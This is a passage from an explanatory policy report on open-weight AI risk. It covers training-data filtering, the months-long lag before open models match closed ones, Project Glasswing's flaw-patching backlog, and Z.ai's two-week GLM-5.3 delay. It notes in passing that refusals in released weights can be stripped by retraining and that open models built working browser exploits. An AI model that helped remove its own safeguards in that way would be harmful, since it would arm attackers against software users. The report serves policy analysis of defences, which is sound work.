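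A developer could in principle sell the complete model to vetted users and publish the weights without the sensitive compartments. But Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will. The largest model in the experiments was about 1% of Beam's size.

GRAM also has to cope with mislabelled documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that when some labels were wrong, earlier methods of confining knowledge to part of a model removed it more completely than filtering did. Even a perfect separation would leave the problem of papers supplied to the model, however, because a model with its virology compartment removed is at best equivalent to a filtered one. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the further difficulty that a sufficiently capable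 model might work out the missing knowledge for itself.

### Why filtering suits cybersecurity poorly

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. Much of virology consists of such facts. Most users rarely need a model to know how a particular virus evades the immune system.

Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a flaw in a browser, a model has to understand how programs use memory, follow code across many files and test its guesses. A good programming assistant needs the same skills. A developer could remove articles about past attacks from the training data, but it couldn't remove the programming knowledge without ruining the model for its main customers.

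Models can also gain hacking ability after the training stage whose data O'Brien and colleagues filtered. Z.ai reports that later training alone, which included practice at finding software flaws, more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Filtering the original documents would not have stopped the model from learning through practice. A model can also look up recent flaws, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment.

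Anthropic also reports, from its research on distillation, that training on a frontier model's answers can help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when those answers contain little about either subject, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. The company published no figures and is campaigning against distillation, so the claim needs an independent test. If the claim is right, it weakens the suggestion that Kimi K3 was poor at hacking because Claude's filters had kept exploits out of its training data. Filtering would then be less reliable in biology too, but the problem is worse for cybersecurity, where a developer could filter carefully and still publish a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

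## What a few months' head start is worth to defenders

If developers can't keep hacking skill out of open-weight models, defenders can still try to prepare before those models are released. Closed models usually reach a dangerous ability first, so anyone watching them can see what attackers will soon be able to download. In AISI's cyber tests, open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, which AISI describes as a short window for defenders to prepare. The value of that window depends on how long the defence takes, and fixing a web browser takes far less time than developing a vaccine.

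### Why dangerous abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the biggest spenders on computing usually get a new ability first and others get it later. Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford any given ability, but the biggest spenders also get more for their money, so they stay ahead.

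Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first in a few companies' models. Pilz and colleagues call the time before malicious people get the same abilities a "critical period", when governments and companies can build defences, partly by using the leading companies' better models. Publishing a model's weights ends this period early, because malicious people can then use the model without waiting until they can afford to train one like it.

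Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks good uses. They want more effort put into adaptation, which means reducing the harm a given AI ability does once it has spread to a given extent.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner combined these ideas in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". A government can keep track of the few most expensive models, but building a model that can help a novice make a particular weapon gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because the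 traces in its soil would be enough to make one.

Toner agrees with supporters of open models that trying to restrict such an ability permanently would be draconian and wouldn't work. But she thinks they are wrong to stop there, because the danger remains. She wants to keep the current practice of releasing open equivalents months or years after closed models. She also wants better forecasts, because she thinks the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee an ability, which may be before any model has it.

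### When defenders start work

Suppose a defence takes D months to put in place, and open-weight models gain an ability L months after closed ones. If defenders start when the closed model appears, people are exposed to attacks with open models for

D − L months

or not at all if the defence takes less time than the lag. If defenders wait for the first attack, people are exposed for D months however long the lag is, and the lag has only postponed the harm.

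Suppose, using made-up figures, that open-weight models lag the frontier by six months and that ten attacks succeed in each month of exposure. If a defence takes two months to put in place, a six-month head start prevents all 20 attacks that would otherwise have happened. If it takes three years, the same head start prevents 60 of 360. Real defences protect some people before others, so the benefit is less clear-cut, but comparing the time a defence takes with the length of the lag is still the right place to begin.

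### Project Glasswing

The best test so far is Project Glasswing. In early April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Google, Microsoft and Apple were among them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and in June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The head start lasted just under five months, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. On one test, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits.

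A few months is long enough to patch a single flaw and give users time to install the fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. Together these take about two months, plus the time needed to check that the flaw is real.

Companies that fix their own code have kept up fairly well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Anthropic's scanning tool, which used a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

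Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have done much worse. The table's May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and its November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
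| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share is low partly because most of the reports are recent. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have no known patch more than five months later. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that patching rate, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years.

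Some of the backlog is harmless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If other projects had similar results, many of the unpatched reports pose little or no danger, but maintainers are also spending scarce time on false alarms. Some had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

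Outsiders disagree about how much Project Glasswing has achieved. The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticizes Anthropic for refusing to release details. Anthropic says details would help attackers before users have installed the fixes. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check the details against it.

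A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Browsers mostly update themselves, but many routers, medical devices and factory machines run old software for years. In the meantime, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed.

That experiment is also discouraging evidence about the value of a head start. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview months earlier, yet GLM-5.3 still broke every version of Firefox it attacked, so Mozilla's work had not removed every flaw an open model could exploit. That work may still have made the attacks slower and more expensive. Chrome withstood the same model, but the experiment can't show whether Google's early access to Mythos was the reason.

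Five months was enough for large companies whose software updates itself to fix many flaws, but it was much too short for volunteer projects and equipment that people rarely update.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. According to the model's documentation, its cyber abilities had developed faster than expected (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which has written a risk framework with Z.ai, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

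During the delay, Z.ai ran more safety evaluations and limited the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. It said it had added safeguards that reject malicious requests. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios.

Such a short delay could do little for software security. Writing one patch takes two weeks on average, which leaves users no time to install it. Z.ai was still notifying projects of the flaws it had found when it announced the model, My Big Plunge reports. Anyone who can retrain the model can remove the added refusals.

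The delay also mainly kept people from running GLM-5.3 privately or modifying it, since customers could already use it through Z.ai's own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still holding back the main model. Flash later built a working exploit in Anthropic's tests.

In the first section's invented example, an open release adds 0.1 successful attacks a year compared with a safeguarded closed model. Delaying that release by two weeks prevents

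0.1 × 2/52 ≈ 0.004 attacks

A short delay is more valuable if the developer is willing to extend it. Two weeks of testing may reveal a danger serious enough to justify holding the weights back for another six months. Z.ai released the weights exactly two weeks after the announcement, and it isn't clear what test result would have stopped the release.

Z.ai's licence may do more to limit misuse than the delay did. It requires some large companies that host the model to pass a security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). That condition still applies after release, and it covers companies that can see how their customers use the model. But it doesn't stop attackers who run the model themselves or hosts that ignore the licence.

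### Vaccines and DNA screening

A head start of a few months is worth less in biology because the main defences take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines tested in large trials that December. That was exceptionally fast, but it still took longer than any summer 2026 estimate of the lag. Billions of doses then had to be made, transported and injected, whereas a company can send a software patch to every customer at almost no cost.

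Defenders also can't finish a vaccine before they know which pathogen they face, and a better AI model may not solve this problem. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They think biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that the spread of some abilities would be unacceptable.

Other defences don't depend on the pathogen. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing treatments that work against many viruses. RAND's Steph Guerra describes a four-layer strategy: limiting access to dangerous information, keeping attackers from getting genetic material, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack quickly enough to deter the next one. Governments could start on all of these now, but most would take years.

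Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the biological defence most like a software patch. Suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This can stop even an attacker with a perfect plan, whichever model produced it. But voluntary screening leaves a gap, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

US policy has made little use of the head start here. Toner points to the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. The heads of several AI companies have since asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Toner thought in 2025 that the head start on models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun. The best open-weight models now probably match the closed models of mid-2025 at answering biology questions, so much of that head start may be gone.

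Even so, a few months can be valuable in biology because the possible harm is so large. In the earlier invented example, a release added 100 expected deaths a year by slightly raising the chance of an engineered pandemic. Delaying that release by six months would prevent 50 expected deaths, even if nobody used the time to prepare.

### Chemical controls

The main defence against chemical weapons is control of their ingredients, which has existed for decades and works the same way whether an attacker learned the recipe from a journal or a model. Defenders therefore need the head start mostly to find gaps in those controls, such as substances that a model might suggest because they aren't on any list.

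Changing the lists can be slow. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add such agents to the treaty's lists, but the change didn't take effect until June 2020, more than two years after the attack. National governments can act faster, but an attacker may then buy from a country that hasn't acted.

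### Whether open models help defenders more

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Their best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in, in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 did work that closed models refused. By May, Anthropic had started a programme that let approved security professionals use its models without some safeguards, but even a company as well known as Hugging Face didn't have that access in July. Small companies and volunteers are even less likely to have it, so open models probably give many defenders help they wouldn't otherwise get.

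Attackers can use the same models, however, and they usually need less time. GLM-5.3 took at most two days to build each of its Firefox exploits, while patching a flaw and getting the fix to users takes about two months. If an attacker and a software maker get a model on the same day and find the same flaw at the same time, the attacker therefore has an advantage at first. The defender gains later, because the flaw is gone for good once everyone has installed the fix.

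This is a good reason to give defenders a strong model first and release it to everyone later. Defenders can use the early months to fix the worst flaws, and the open release then helps people who didn't get early access. The timing of a release can matter as much as the decision to release.

The attacker's advantage lasts much longer in biology than in cybersecurity. An open model might help a laboratory design a vaccine sooner, but most of the delay comes later, in trials and manufacturing, which a model can't speed up in the same way as the analysis of a break-in. The Hugging Face case is therefore weak evidence against Amodei's argument about viruses, and it doesn't show that openness favours defenders in general, because it involved a kind of defence that happens to be fast.

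### When a lag lowers total harm

The lag between frontier and open-weight models lowers total harm if defenders start work before the open release and complete lasting protections. They need to know which ability is coming and have access to a model that already has it, or at least good information about it. The lag helps less if attackers can already get the same ability from a closed model, because defenders are then exposed before the open release.

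A lag between frontier and open-weight models mostly postpones harm if people wait for a disaster before they act, or if defenders lack something other than time. Another six months would let software maintainers patch more flaws, but they would probably still fall further behind on vulnerability reports unless someone paid for more maintainers. The extra time also wouldn't produce a DNA screening law if Congress had no intention of passing one.

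Delay alone can still prevent harm if the danger will end on a fixed date. If hospitals will replace their vulnerable equipment in 2030 regardless, delaying the start of attacks by six months means six fewer months of attacks in total.

A steady lag can also become less useful as AI progress speeds up. Suppose each new dangerous ability requires a year of preparation. If one appears every two years, defenders can prepare for them one at a time, but if one appears every four months, they have to prepare for three at once. Toner fears this kind of situation and doesn't claim that adaptation would succeed.

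She also warns that someone might find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. Z.ai did something similar when it trained GLM-5.2 further to make GLM-5.3. The company gave two weeks' notice before publishing the new model, but someone who similarly improved downloaded weights might give defenders no warning.
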